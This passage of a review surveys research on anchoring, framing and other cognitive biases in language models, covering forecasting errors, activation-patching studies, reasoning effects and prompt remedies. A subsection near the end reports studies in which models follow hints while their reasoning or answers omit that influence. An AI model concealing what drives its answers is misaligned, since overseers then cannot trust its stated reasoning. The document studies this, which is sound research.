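The correlation overstates how much the models share a fault, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two perfect forecasters who both give an event its true chance of 60 per cent have identical errors whatever happens. But chance can't explain all of the correlation. The human community's Brier score was 0.084 on the same questions, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so chance can account for no more than about half of the models' squared error. On these figures, at least a third of the correlation must come from something else, possibly a shared bias or a shared lack of news that people had.

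Agents that trade with each other can also make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents traded on each question. All ten were right together or wrong together far more often than the roughly one question in 300 expected of independent agents with the same average accuracy. Post-training on preferences, the cause named in the title, may not be the only cause, because every agent also saw the current market price before betting.

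Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared 15 models with Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, where lower is better. The market's forecasts from the latest date covered by any model's training data scored 0.132, so more recent news doesn't explain the gap. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the average scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would score. A weighted combination of the models' forecasts, fitted to older questions, scored 0.241.

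Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while accuracy had almost no relation to weight (−0.08). With only 15 models, the 0.48 is suggestive at best. Douven stresses that uncorrelated errors are different from mere spread. For example, forecasts of 20 and 40 per cent for an event that happens are far apart, but both are too low, and so is their average.

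Accuracy still matters when choosing which models to combine. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models made highly correlated predictions on Metaculus questions. The best combinations joined accurate models that differed from each other, and Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its predictions were less like the rest. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams of identical copies, but none of their 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

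Tao and colleagues tested newer models on the same evidence. On each question's final recording, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, while the market scored 0.176. The average of the four models' forecasts was no better than the best single model. As the events approached, the models agreed more with each other, but their scores changed little.

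Tao and colleagues also showed Gemini the market's prices while it traded. Its disagreement with the market fell by about half, and its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's. If a crowd of models had all moved towards this anchor, their answers would have become less varied and, on these questions, more accurate.

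## Why does a model follow an anchor?

When Gemini moved towards the market's price, it was following good evidence. Many small models also move towards a number from a slot machine, which is evidence of nothing. Four explanations for this behaviour make different predictions about when the effect should appear.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is copying. Text repeats itself, so a model trained to predict text learns to reuse tokens that are already in the prompt. If A B appeared earlier and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes experiments that look for the parts of a model that do this matching. A number may therefore become more probable as an answer just because it is in the prompt. If copying explains anchoring, answers should cluster at exactly the anchor, regardless of the source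 given for the number.

A model may also have learned to anchor from people, since its training text contains many prices, offers and estimates by writers who had just seen another number. If so, the effect should exist before post-training, and models trained on different text should anchor differently.

Or the model may treat the number as a hint, because people usually mention numbers for a reason. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a similar argument about wording. The phrase "clear and easy to comprehend" in a grading prompt suggests that ease can't be taken for granted, which may make the judge stricter. If models treat numbers as hints, a relevant number should have a stronger effect than an irrelevant one, and labeling a number as random should weaken its effect.

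Finally, a model may follow an anchor because it learned little about the quantity in training. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a prompt that says the capital of Ireland is Rome, then asks for the capital. The prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. When the model has learned little, as with an obscure quantity, almost any cue could determine its answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) tested this with real and invented names. For 73 of 122 types of open question, added context swayed the model Pythia-6.9b significantly less when the name was real. The smallest model tested, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real names.

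These explanations can all be true. Weak knowledge explains when a model's answer is easy to change, but not why the answer moves towards the anchor. Copying describes what the model does, and human text is one place it could have learned to do that.

### What the output probabilities show

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on five questions about the make-up of the United Nations, such as the share of members that are Asian. He asked each question with anchors of 10 and 65, and again with a second pair, also 55 points apart. For each prompt, he recorded the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

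The expected answer was higher under the high anchor in 58 of the 60 combinations of model, question and anchor pair. Dividing each model's average shift by 55 gives an anchoring index, which ranges from 0.10 for Phi-2 to 0.44 for Gemma-2B.

Some of Llama-2-7B's answers look like copies of the anchor. After the high anchor, its expected answer was within six points of the anchor in all ten cases, and within one point in six of them. The European Union's 27 members make up about 14 per cent of the United Nations, but the model's expected answer for their share was 30.9 after an anchor of 30 and 84.2 after an anchor of 85. A model that simply copies should follow low anchors as readily as high ones, but the anchor of 30 was the only low one that Llama-2-7B followed so closely. On the other nine, its expected answer was between 8 and 63 points above the anchor.

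A partial shift toward the anchor doesn't rule out copying. Suppose a model normally answers 30 and the anchor is 65. If the model copies the anchor in 40 per cent of runs and otherwise ignores it, its average answer is 44. A model that always adjusts its answer to 44 has the same average, so distinguishing the two requires looking at the distribution of answers, which has two peaks for the first model and one for the second.

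### How much of the change belongs to the anchor?

Valencia-Clavijo also measured the anchor's contribution to each answer's log-probability with Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power. The method deletes the other parts of the prompt in every possible combination, compares the answer's log-probability with and without the anchor each time, and averages the differences.

Here is an invented example with three parts, namely the anchor, a comparison question and the final question. The answer of interest is "65%".

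| Other parts in the prompt | Probability of "65%" without the anchor | Probability of "65%" with the anchor | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Comparison question | 0.002 | 0.008 | 1.39 |
| Final question | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.69 |
| Both questions | 0.005 | 0.040 | 2.08 |

The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average of the last column, 1.21, so adding the anchor multiplies the probability of "65%" by about 3.4. The same calculation gives 0.87 for the comparison question and 1.44 for the final question. The three values add up to 3.52, but the log-probability rises by 3.69 from the empty prompt to the full one, so each value is only roughly that part's share of the change.

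The real prompts had four parts, including a phrase such as "The spinner stopped at" that introduced the number, so each needed 16 versions. For Gemma-2B and the question about South American countries, the expected answer was 23.4 after an anchor of 10 and 52.1 after an anchor of 65. The anchor's Banzhaf value, averaged over all 101 answers, was 2.45 higher for 65 than for 10, which corresponds to a factor of about 11.5. For GPT-Neo, the expected answer rose in all ten cases, but the anchor's average Banzhaf value fell in eight of them. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that a shift in the answers doesn't necessarily come with a larger contribution from the anchor.

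The averaging makes that conclusion less informative than it sounds. The versions without a number are identical in the two conditions, so they cancel when he subtracts one average from the other. The difference measures only whether the answers from 0% to 100% became more probable overall, not whether high answers became more probable relative to low ones. Only the number differed between GPT-Neo's prompts, so the number must have caused the shift. Comparing the Banzhaf values of answers near the anchor with those of answers further away would directly measure the pull toward the anchor.

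### Activation patching

Neither method looks inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and in each layer every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the layer updates. Attention components bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward components then transform each token's activation separately. Researchers can copy an activation from one run into another and see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two landmarks:

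1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the city. Repeating the third step for other layers and tokens maps where such information sits. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the information may be somewhere else or the model may carry it along several routes at once.

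Huang and colleagues used a variant of this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ten SynAnchors questions that had already produced anchoring. They first ran the full prompt, including the anchor. They then added random noise to key tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower" and the subject of the question. Finally, they restored one activation at a time to its value from the first run and measured how far the answer probabilities returned to their original values.

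Restoring the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" helped only before the middle of the model's 32 layers, and less than restoring the subject of the question did. The model's earlier reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had little effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring acts in shallow layers, around the stage where the model combines pieces of words into meaningful units. They see a partial similarity to selective accessibility in people.

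The word "shallow" is stronger than the experiment can support. By the middle layers, attention may already have passed the anchor's information to the position where the model writes its answer. Restoring the anchor's own position would then have little effect, even if later layers contributed most to the anchoring effect. Huang and colleagues tracked the tokens of the hint and the question but recorded only averages for the rest, so they could easily have missed an effect at that final position. Their measure also shows only that a token affects the answer, which is bound to be true of the question's subject, and not whether the token moves the answer towards the anchor.

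### Tracing the pull to pathways

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a June 2026 paper by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, uses a measure that does have a direction. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, including the true value and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and the control prompt kept the sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. (A base model has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned one has had further training to follow requests.)

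All four models moved towards the anchors. The shifts are fractions of the range between the lowest and highest options, so adding the downward and upward shifts gives a rough anchoring index. This index is 0.34 for instruction-tuned Qwen, 0.25 for base Qwen, and 0.08 to 0.09 for the two Llama models.

The internal analysis measures the model's logit for the correct option minus its logit for the anchor's option. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the difference is 2.0 in the control and 0.5 after the anchor, the anchor has reduced it by 1.5, and the analysis looks for the parts of the model that account for that reduction.

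Patching every part separately would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation. It multiplies the amount by which a part's signal changes between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the logit difference to that signal. They ranked single components, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. To test a ranking, they kept the top-ranked parts as they were in the control run and set everything else to its state in the anchored run. If the logit difference then comes out at 1.7, the kept parts have recovered

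(1.7 − 0.5) ÷ (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

of the effect. The overall score for a ranking averages this recovery over circuits of every size. The best edge method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, the best node method between 0.60 and 0.71, and random edges between 0.25 and 0.33. (A ranking scores 0.25 if it recovers nothing with half of the parts and everything with all of them, so the random edges did almost nothing.) Anchoring in these models therefore looks like a matter of how components pass information to each other, and there is no sign of a few "biased" components that somebody could switch off.

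High and low anchors acted through much the same pathways. At least two thirds of the top 5 per cent of edges were the same for both, and edges ranked on one kind of anchor worked nearly as well for the other. In the Llama models, the important edges started mostly in earlier layers, which partly agrees with the findings of Huang and colleagues, who studied one of the same models. In the Qwen models, they started in the middle and later layers, so the early-layer pattern does not hold for all models.

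Instruction tuning kept the pathways in roughly the same layers but changed which edges mattered most. In base Qwen, the top 5 per cent of edges recovered 92 per cent of the effect of low anchors, while the top edges from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29 per cent.

### What a location does and does not explain

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) defines localisation as finding the parts of a model that matter for a behaviour, without explaining what they compute. A pathway that carries the slot machine's number to the answer could be part of a mechanism that copies the number or one that weighs hints. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) separates exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to see which are involved, from confirmatory patching, which tests a whole proposed circuit. Huang and colleagues' experiment is exploratory,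 while the recovery test on the Qwen and Llama models comes closer to confirmation. Even then, Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of measure and corruption method can lead to very different conclusions about which parts matter.

The pathways found by comparing a number with a row of Xs might carry any number in a prompt, including a surveyor's measurement that the model should use. Running the same analysis with an informative anchor would show whether informative and uninformative numbers take different pathways. If they share one, disabling it would reduce anchoring but also damage the model's ability to use evidence.

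### Confidence, right or wrong

Owusu and Feldman asked which answers an anchor moves most. They tested a base, an instruction-tuned and a distilled model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. The distilled models were trained on output from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They asked each of 50 questions with no anchor, a low anchor or a high anchor, and the anchor again came from a slot machine. When asking how old Gandhi was when he died (78), for example, they used anchors of 64 and 79 and compared the model's probabilities for nine possible ages.

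Certainty here means the highest probability the model gives to any answer without an anchor. Susceptibility is the total variation distance between the answer probabilities with and without the anchor, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If three answers go from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 40, 30 and 30, the distance is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.10.

Across all the models, this distance fell by about 0.04 for each one-standard-deviation increase in certainty (p = .001). The error in the model's unanchored answer added nothing significant once the analysis included certainty (p = .48). A model that is sure Gandhi died at 70 resists the slot machine's number about as well as one that is sure he died at 78. The main results held on a larger set of 99 questions, though in instruction-tuned Qwen, accuracy was also significantly related to susceptibility.

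Part of this result follows from how probabilities work. Suppose an anchor always multiplies the odds of one answer by 2.7. If the model gives that answer a 50 per cent chance, the chance rises to 73 per cent. If the model is 95 per cent sure of another answer, the chance rises only from 5 to 12.4 per cent. The increase is about three times as large for the uncertain model, regardless of which answer is correct. The finding therefore fits the weak-knowledge explanation well, but it provides little evidence about why the anchor changes the odds.

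### What post-training changes

The table gives each model's results separately. The second column shows how much the distance changes when that model's certainty rises by one standard deviation. The other two show how often the expected answer moved towards the anchor; chance would be 50 per cent.

| Model | Change in distance with certainty | Towards the low anchor (%) | Towards the high anchor (%) |
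|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −0.055 | 92 | 92 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 64 | 78 |
| Llama, distilled | −0.066 | 92 | 84 |
| Qwen, base | −0.023 | 92 | 96 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 50 | 86 |
| Qwen, distilled | −0.017 | 74 | 90 |

Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. When they pool the two base models, certainty has no clear effect (−0.012, p = .54), and the link is significantly stronger in the instruction-tuned and distilled groups. In the individual models, though, instruction tuning strengthened the link in Qwen but left it unchanged in Llama, and the distilled Qwen model had the weakest link of all. Distillation may not be the cause, because that model was built from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the pooled base result is weak because the two base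 models' confidence scales don't match.

High anchors changed the probabilities more than low ones in all six models, significantly so in four. But the anchors may not have been equally far from the models' usual answers, and the distance measure includes movement in any direction. Instruction-tuned Qwen moved towards low anchors only half the time, which looks more like instability than anchoring. The extra sentence may have caused some of that, because the control prompt didn't mention a slot machine. With the row of Xs as the control, the same model moved towards low anchors on 75 per cent of questions. In that study, instruction-tuned Llama also shifted further after low anchors than after high ones, so high anchors don't always have the stronger effect.

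The base models moved towards the anchors on at least 92 per cent of questions, so post-training isn't needed to produce the effect, and a habit of agreeing with users can't be its only source. Post-training can still alter biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that three other biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, though they didn't test anchoring.

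Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) later separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then compared the resulting models' scores on 32 biases, including anchoring. On a scale from 0 (no grouping) to 1 (perfectly separate groups), grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. Pretraining mattered more, but neither grouping was strong. These results support the human-text explanation of anchoring only indirectly, because the grouping scores pool all 32 biases and the two pretrained models differ in architecture and size as well as in training text.

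### How the explanations compare

Direct copying can't fully explain anchoring, because models also followed anchors when they had to answer with a letter. To copy in that format, a model would have to find the option that matches the anchor and then give its letter. Even that doesn't explain why instruction-tuned Qwen moved away from the high anchor, by 42 per cent of the range, when Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman cut the number of options to two. An anchor that is one of only two options should be very easy to copy. The model may have learned to avoid an answer that looks like an obvious lure.

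The hint explanation fits the newer commercial models best. In Jhang's experiment, they nearly ignored a number labelled as random but shifted their answers a lot when the same number was attributed to a reliable reference. The explanation fits the small models badly because they followed numbers from wheels and slot machines, unless they can't tell that such numbers are random. Combining Jhang's two labels with Owusu and Feldman's measure of certainty would separate the hint explanation from the weak-knowledge one. At equal certainty, the label should still matter if models treat numbers as hints, but not if any cue can move an uncertain model.

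### From small open models to the largest ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Patching needs access to a model's internals, which commercial providers don't give to outside researchers, and many providers don't expose full output probabilities either.

The link with confidence is the finding most likely to hold in larger models, because it follows partly from arithmetic. Bose's results for the much larger gpt-oss-120B fit this link. Anchors did not pull the model's answers on general knowledge, but they pulled its answers on invented commodities almost completely. The location of the pathways is the finding least likely to carry over, since it already differs between two model families of similar size. Models that ignore a slot machine altogether may have no such pull to trace.

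A further difficulty is that Owusu and Feldman scored the candidate answers directly after the question, without letting the distilled reasoning models write out any reasoning first. In normal use, these models write a long stretch of text before they answer, and that text can change both how certain they are and how much the anchor affects the answer.

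## Does more reasoning make a model harder to sway?

If a language model's biases come from quick judgement, a long stretch of reasoning before the answer should weaken them.

### The prediction from dual-process theory

According to dual-process theories in psychology, anchoring and framing effects come from fast, automatic thinking, and slow, effortful deliberation can correct them. Kraishan uses these theories to predict that if a language model's reasoning text works like human deliberation, the model's biases should shrink as it reasons more.

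Evidence from people doesn't clearly support the view that more reasoning reduces anchoring. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time on anchoring, and Huang and colleagues note that incentives and warnings don't reliably reduce it. According to the selective accessibility account, an anchor automatically brings matching facts to mind. If so, thinking for longer may just mean working with a slanted set of facts. Something similar can happen in a model. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b began unsure of an answer and grew more confident as it reasoned. In other cases, it made up details that supported its first guess.

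### Evidence that reasoning helps

The two reasoning models in SynAnchors anchored least often overall, but only slightly less often than GPT-4o, and the three models differ in much more than reasoning.

The price negotiations by Takenami and colleagues allow a closer comparison, because QwQ is a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5. The table shows how much the buyer's score fell when the seller opened with a high price. A buyer scores 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept.

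| Buyer | Loss, buyer not warned | Loss, buyer warned of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

For an apartment that the seller wanted to let at $2,550 and the buyer wanted for $1,530, one point is worth $714, so the high opening offer would cost Qwen2.5 about $290 and QwQ about $190. But o1 lost as much as GPT-4o unless the prompt included a warning, so in that pair reasoning only helped the model act on a warning.

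Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases with 220 scenario templates and about 2.9 million responses. Their resistance score is 1 minus the share of answers that show the bias. They report that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models of similar size but did not show comparable gains on other biases. The R1 versions they tested were smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's output. The table pairs each reasoning model with an ordinary one of the same family and size.

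| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Resistance to framing | Resistance to anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 0.60 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1 version | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1 version | 0.37 → 0.83 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → R1 version | 0.36 → 0.69 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1 version | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B → R1 version | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.62 |

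Resistance to framing rose by 0.26 on average and resistance to anchoring by only 0.01. The claim about other biases is slightly too strong for QwQ-32B, whose resistance to judging by stereotypes rose by 0.19, nearly as much as its resistance to framing did.

The framing questions may explain the gain. In one, the first surgeon has an 11 per cent mortality rate and the second has an 83 per cent success rate, and choosing the second counts as biased. This question has a right answer, which a model can find by subtracting 11 from 100. A model that writes out its working is more likely to do the subtraction. But that doesn't show that the model would choose the same way when a choice with no right answer is described in two equivalent ways.

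The same doubt applies to the clearest difference between reasoning and conversational models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles. Reasoning models tended to take the option with the higher average payoff, and they weren't much affected by the order of the options or by whether outcomes were framed as gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training for mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference.

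The study scores consistency between frames as

1 − average |share choosing an option in the gain version − (1 − share choosing it in the loss version)|

A model gets full marks if its choice reverses when gains become losses. Suppose one option is a 70 per cent chance of $100 and the other is a sure $60. The gamble has the higher average gain ($70 against $60) but also the higher average loss, so a model that compares averages takes the gamble for gains and the sure option for losses. Someone who always avoids risk would take the sure option both times and score zero. Reasoning models may therefore do better partly because they calculate averages. The study also uses only three basic pairs of gambles.

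### Varying the amount of reasoning

In an October 2026 study, Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the questions fixed. The questions were 30 managerial vignettes from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan because of what one has already invested), availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias.

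The seven models came from four families. Kraishan tested a reasoning version and an ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and compared GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and ran every version of every vignette ten times, for 12,350 calls. Kraishan discarded about 1,300 of these because DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model kept reasoning when the limit was zero.

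A model may write less than its ceiling allows, so the table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per call.

| Model | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the limit on reasoning tokens from 1,024 to 8,192 increased Claude's reasoning by 42 per cent and GPT-5.1's by almost nothing. The service that relayed the requests converted the limit into a general effort level for GPT-5.1, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded it. A graph of bias against the limit would appear to show that large increases in reasoning have no effect, even though those increases never happened. Kraishan therefore measures reasoning by the number of tokens each model used.

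This choice has a drawback because the experimenter sets only the ceiling, and the number of tokens used also depends on the model and the prompt. If confusing vignettes make a model both write more and show more bias, token count and bias will rise together even if reasoning does no harm. Switching reasoning on and off in Claude and GPT-5.1 avoids most of this problem.

### No reliable reduction in bias

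The main comparison uses the size of the shifts, regardless of direction. Reasoning models had slightly larger shifts in all four families, by 0.031 on average (95 per cent interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157), or about a third of an option on an 11-option scale. This does not show that reasoning makes bias worse. However, the largest average reduction within the interval is only 0.01, which is small compared with the scores of 0.24 to 0.29 for the ordinary OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models.

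The overall average is less informative about anchoring, because only 5 of the 30 vignettes tested it. If reasoning had halved the average anchoring score of 0.163 and changed nothing else, the overall average would have fallen by only 0.014. Qwen3's reasoning version had the lowest anchoring score (0.11) and ordinary Claude had the highest (0.20), so reasoning could still reduce anchoring modestly.

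No model's bias fell reliably as it used more tokens. Claude's results are fairly informative. Its score rose by 0.003 for each doubling, or about 0.03 between no reasoning and 620 tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's score rose by 0.008 per doubling (p = .018), but its reasoning was in effect either off or fixed at about 117 tokens. Qwen3's results leave the question open. One analysis gives a fall of 0.066 per doubling, which would be a substantial benefit but is far from significant (p = .213), and a second shows no trend.

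### Framing in the wrong direction

Anchoring was the only bias that shifted answers in the same direction as it does in people, with a mean score of 0.163 (corrected p = .037). Framing shifted them in the opposite direction by about a third of the scale (mean score −0.336, p = .010). Escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and loss aversion also tended in the opposite direction in all seven models, but not reliably across vignettes. Availability had no clear effect.

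The reversal is surprising because Malberg and colleagues found a positive average framing score with the same benchmark. Kraishan lists three differences between the studies: repeated answers, the small sample of vignettes and the newer models. The newer models can't be the whole explanation. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on four scenarios like the 600-lives problem. When the models answered directly, all six chose the safe option less often in the loss wording, as people do. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. A Qwen3 model chose the safe option in 98 per cent of runs with the gain wording and 28 per cent with the loss wording.

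Kraishan argues that vignette sampling alone wouldn't reverse the sign in all seven models. But every model answered the same five framing vignettes, so unusual vignettes could have affected them all in the same way. A mistake in coding the human direction could have done the same. A larger sample from the benchmark, scored the same way, would show whether the reversal is general.

### Restating the numbers

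For the anchoring vignettes, Kraishan added a condition in which the model had to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, by 0.015 on average (p = .057). A sign test, which counts only the direction of change, gives p = .063, the lowest value possible with five vignettes. The design therefore had little chance of producing a significant result unless the changes were very uniform.

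The reduction is also small, at about 9 per cent of the anchoring score, and DeepSeek-V3's score rose. Kraishan contrasts restating numbers with reasoning, which did not reliably lower any bias, but neither result is firm enough to show that restating numbers works better.

### How both sets of results can hold

The studies in which reasoning helped mostly used questions that a model can answer by calculation, for example by converting a mortality rate into a success rate or working out the average payoff of a gamble. Kraishan's vignettes require a judgement on a scale, and longer reasoning doesn't supply a missing fact. The logic problems by Zheng and colleagues fit this pattern, since irrelevant rules reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy far less when it reasoned.

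Even on problems with a right answer, more reasoning doesn't always make a model harder to sway. In simple counting tasks from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too heavily on how the problem was framed.

The answer also depends on how a study scores framing effects. Knipper and colleagues count a model that shifts strongly in the opposite direction from humans as resistant to framing, because none of its answers show the human bias. Kraishan counts the same shift as a large bias. Reasoning models could therefore score well in one study and badly in the other while behaving the same way in both.

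Comparing two models also doesn't isolate the effect of more reasoning. QwQ had extra training as well as extra text, and either could have made it a better negotiator. Comparisons within a single model are rarer. In Jhang's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the reliable reference less closely at high reasoning effort than at low effort. This is a hint that more reasoning can weaken the effect of an informative anchor, though the intervals overlap. In Kraishan's test, the two models whose reasoning could be switched off used a few hundred reasoning tokens, and no model used more than about 3,400, so the test can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

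### Whether the reasoning mentions the cue

Reasoning that doesn't remove a bias might still reveal it to a reader. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, keeping the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and checking whether its reasoning shows the hint's influence. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts the influence as shown only if the reasoning gives the hint as a reason for the answer, not if it merely mentions the hint.

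A user who sees only a model's final answer could easily miss a hint that the model openly discussed in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Two other models did so in 98 per cent of their reasoning texts and in 3 to 5 per cent of their answers. These were extreme cases. The overall rate of acknowledgement was 70 per cent with one classification method and 83 per cent with another.

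How a cue is given also affects how often models report using it. They report following a direct suggestion more often than following an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports similar variation across 15 reasoning models when the cue was a preference. More reasoning effort made the GPT-OSS models report using the cue more often, but the rate still depended on how the cue was given.

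Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a hint can change a model's answer by changing its reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that the hint may slightly bias many steps, with the effect building up. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, larger token budgets made models mention hints much more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

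Direct evidence on numerical anchors is scarce. Huang and colleagues used a language model to check DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on SynAnchors and found fewer mentions of the anchor on questions where the anchor had less effect. They infer that other information dilutes the anchor's effect, but a model could just as plausibly mention the anchor because it is using it. In Kraishan's restatement test, the model mentioned the anchor because it was instructed to, and anchoring fell slightly, so mentioning a number doesn't by itself seem to strengthen its effect.

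## Which changes to the prompt reduce the effects?

Researchers have tried many easy remedies besides Kraishan's instruction to restate the numbers in a prompt. They have told the model to ignore a cue, to watch for bias or to reason more carefully. They have also asked for the answer in a different form, or added figures to balance the first. The simplest remedy is to leave the cue out.

### A smaller shift is not always a better answer

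Suppose a bridge is 300 metres long and a model estimates 400 metres when the prompt contains no anchor. With an anchoring index of 0.4, an anchor of 200 lowers the estimate to 320 and an anchor of 600 raises it to 480. A prompt change that removed the anchoring would return both estimates to 400. The error after the high anchor would fall from 180 metres to 100, but the error after the low anchor would rise from 20 to 100, so the average error would stay at 100.

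A test of a remedy should therefore measure both how close the answers are to the truth and how far the cue still moves them. It must also include prompts with the new instruction but without the cue, because the instruction alone can change the answers.

### Telling the model to ignore an expert

Lou and Sun tried four additions to the prompt on their 12 questions with experts' predictions. The additions told the model to reason step by step, to state general principles before reasoning, to ignore the expert's figure, or to review and correct its own reasoning. The baseline was the same prompt with no addition. The anchoring index for each question is the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the two experts' predictions. The table shows the average index over the 12 questions.

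| Addition to the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the expert | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the additions changed GPT-4's index much, and GPT-4o's rose slightly with each of them. Under the ignore instruction, the rise comes from three questions on which GPT-4o had previously followed the experts only partly. This is weak evidence that the instruction backfires, but nothing in the table suggests that it helps.

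Relying on an expert's prediction can be reasonable, but a model that does so after being told to ignore the prediction is not following the instruction. On one question, each model's average answers under the two predictions still differed by exactly as much as the predictions did.

The instruction's wording may have contributed. The hint attributed the prediction to somebody such as "Tom from PTF" (Play the Future, the prediction game that supplied the questions), while the instruction called it "an answer from a PTF expert". The word "expert" makes the figure seem more credible in the same sentence that tells the model to ignore it. Lou and Sun also cite *Human bias in AI models?* (2024), which tried chain-of-thought prompting and a different ignore instruction on five financial questions. Neither consistently reduced anchoring across models.

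### Warning a judge about earlier scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions on GPT-4.1 when it was used to score one summary. The first required it to analyse each scoring criterion separately before giving a score. The second was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They ran each prompt 100 times without metadata and 100 times at each of four prior scores, from 1.0 to 3.9.

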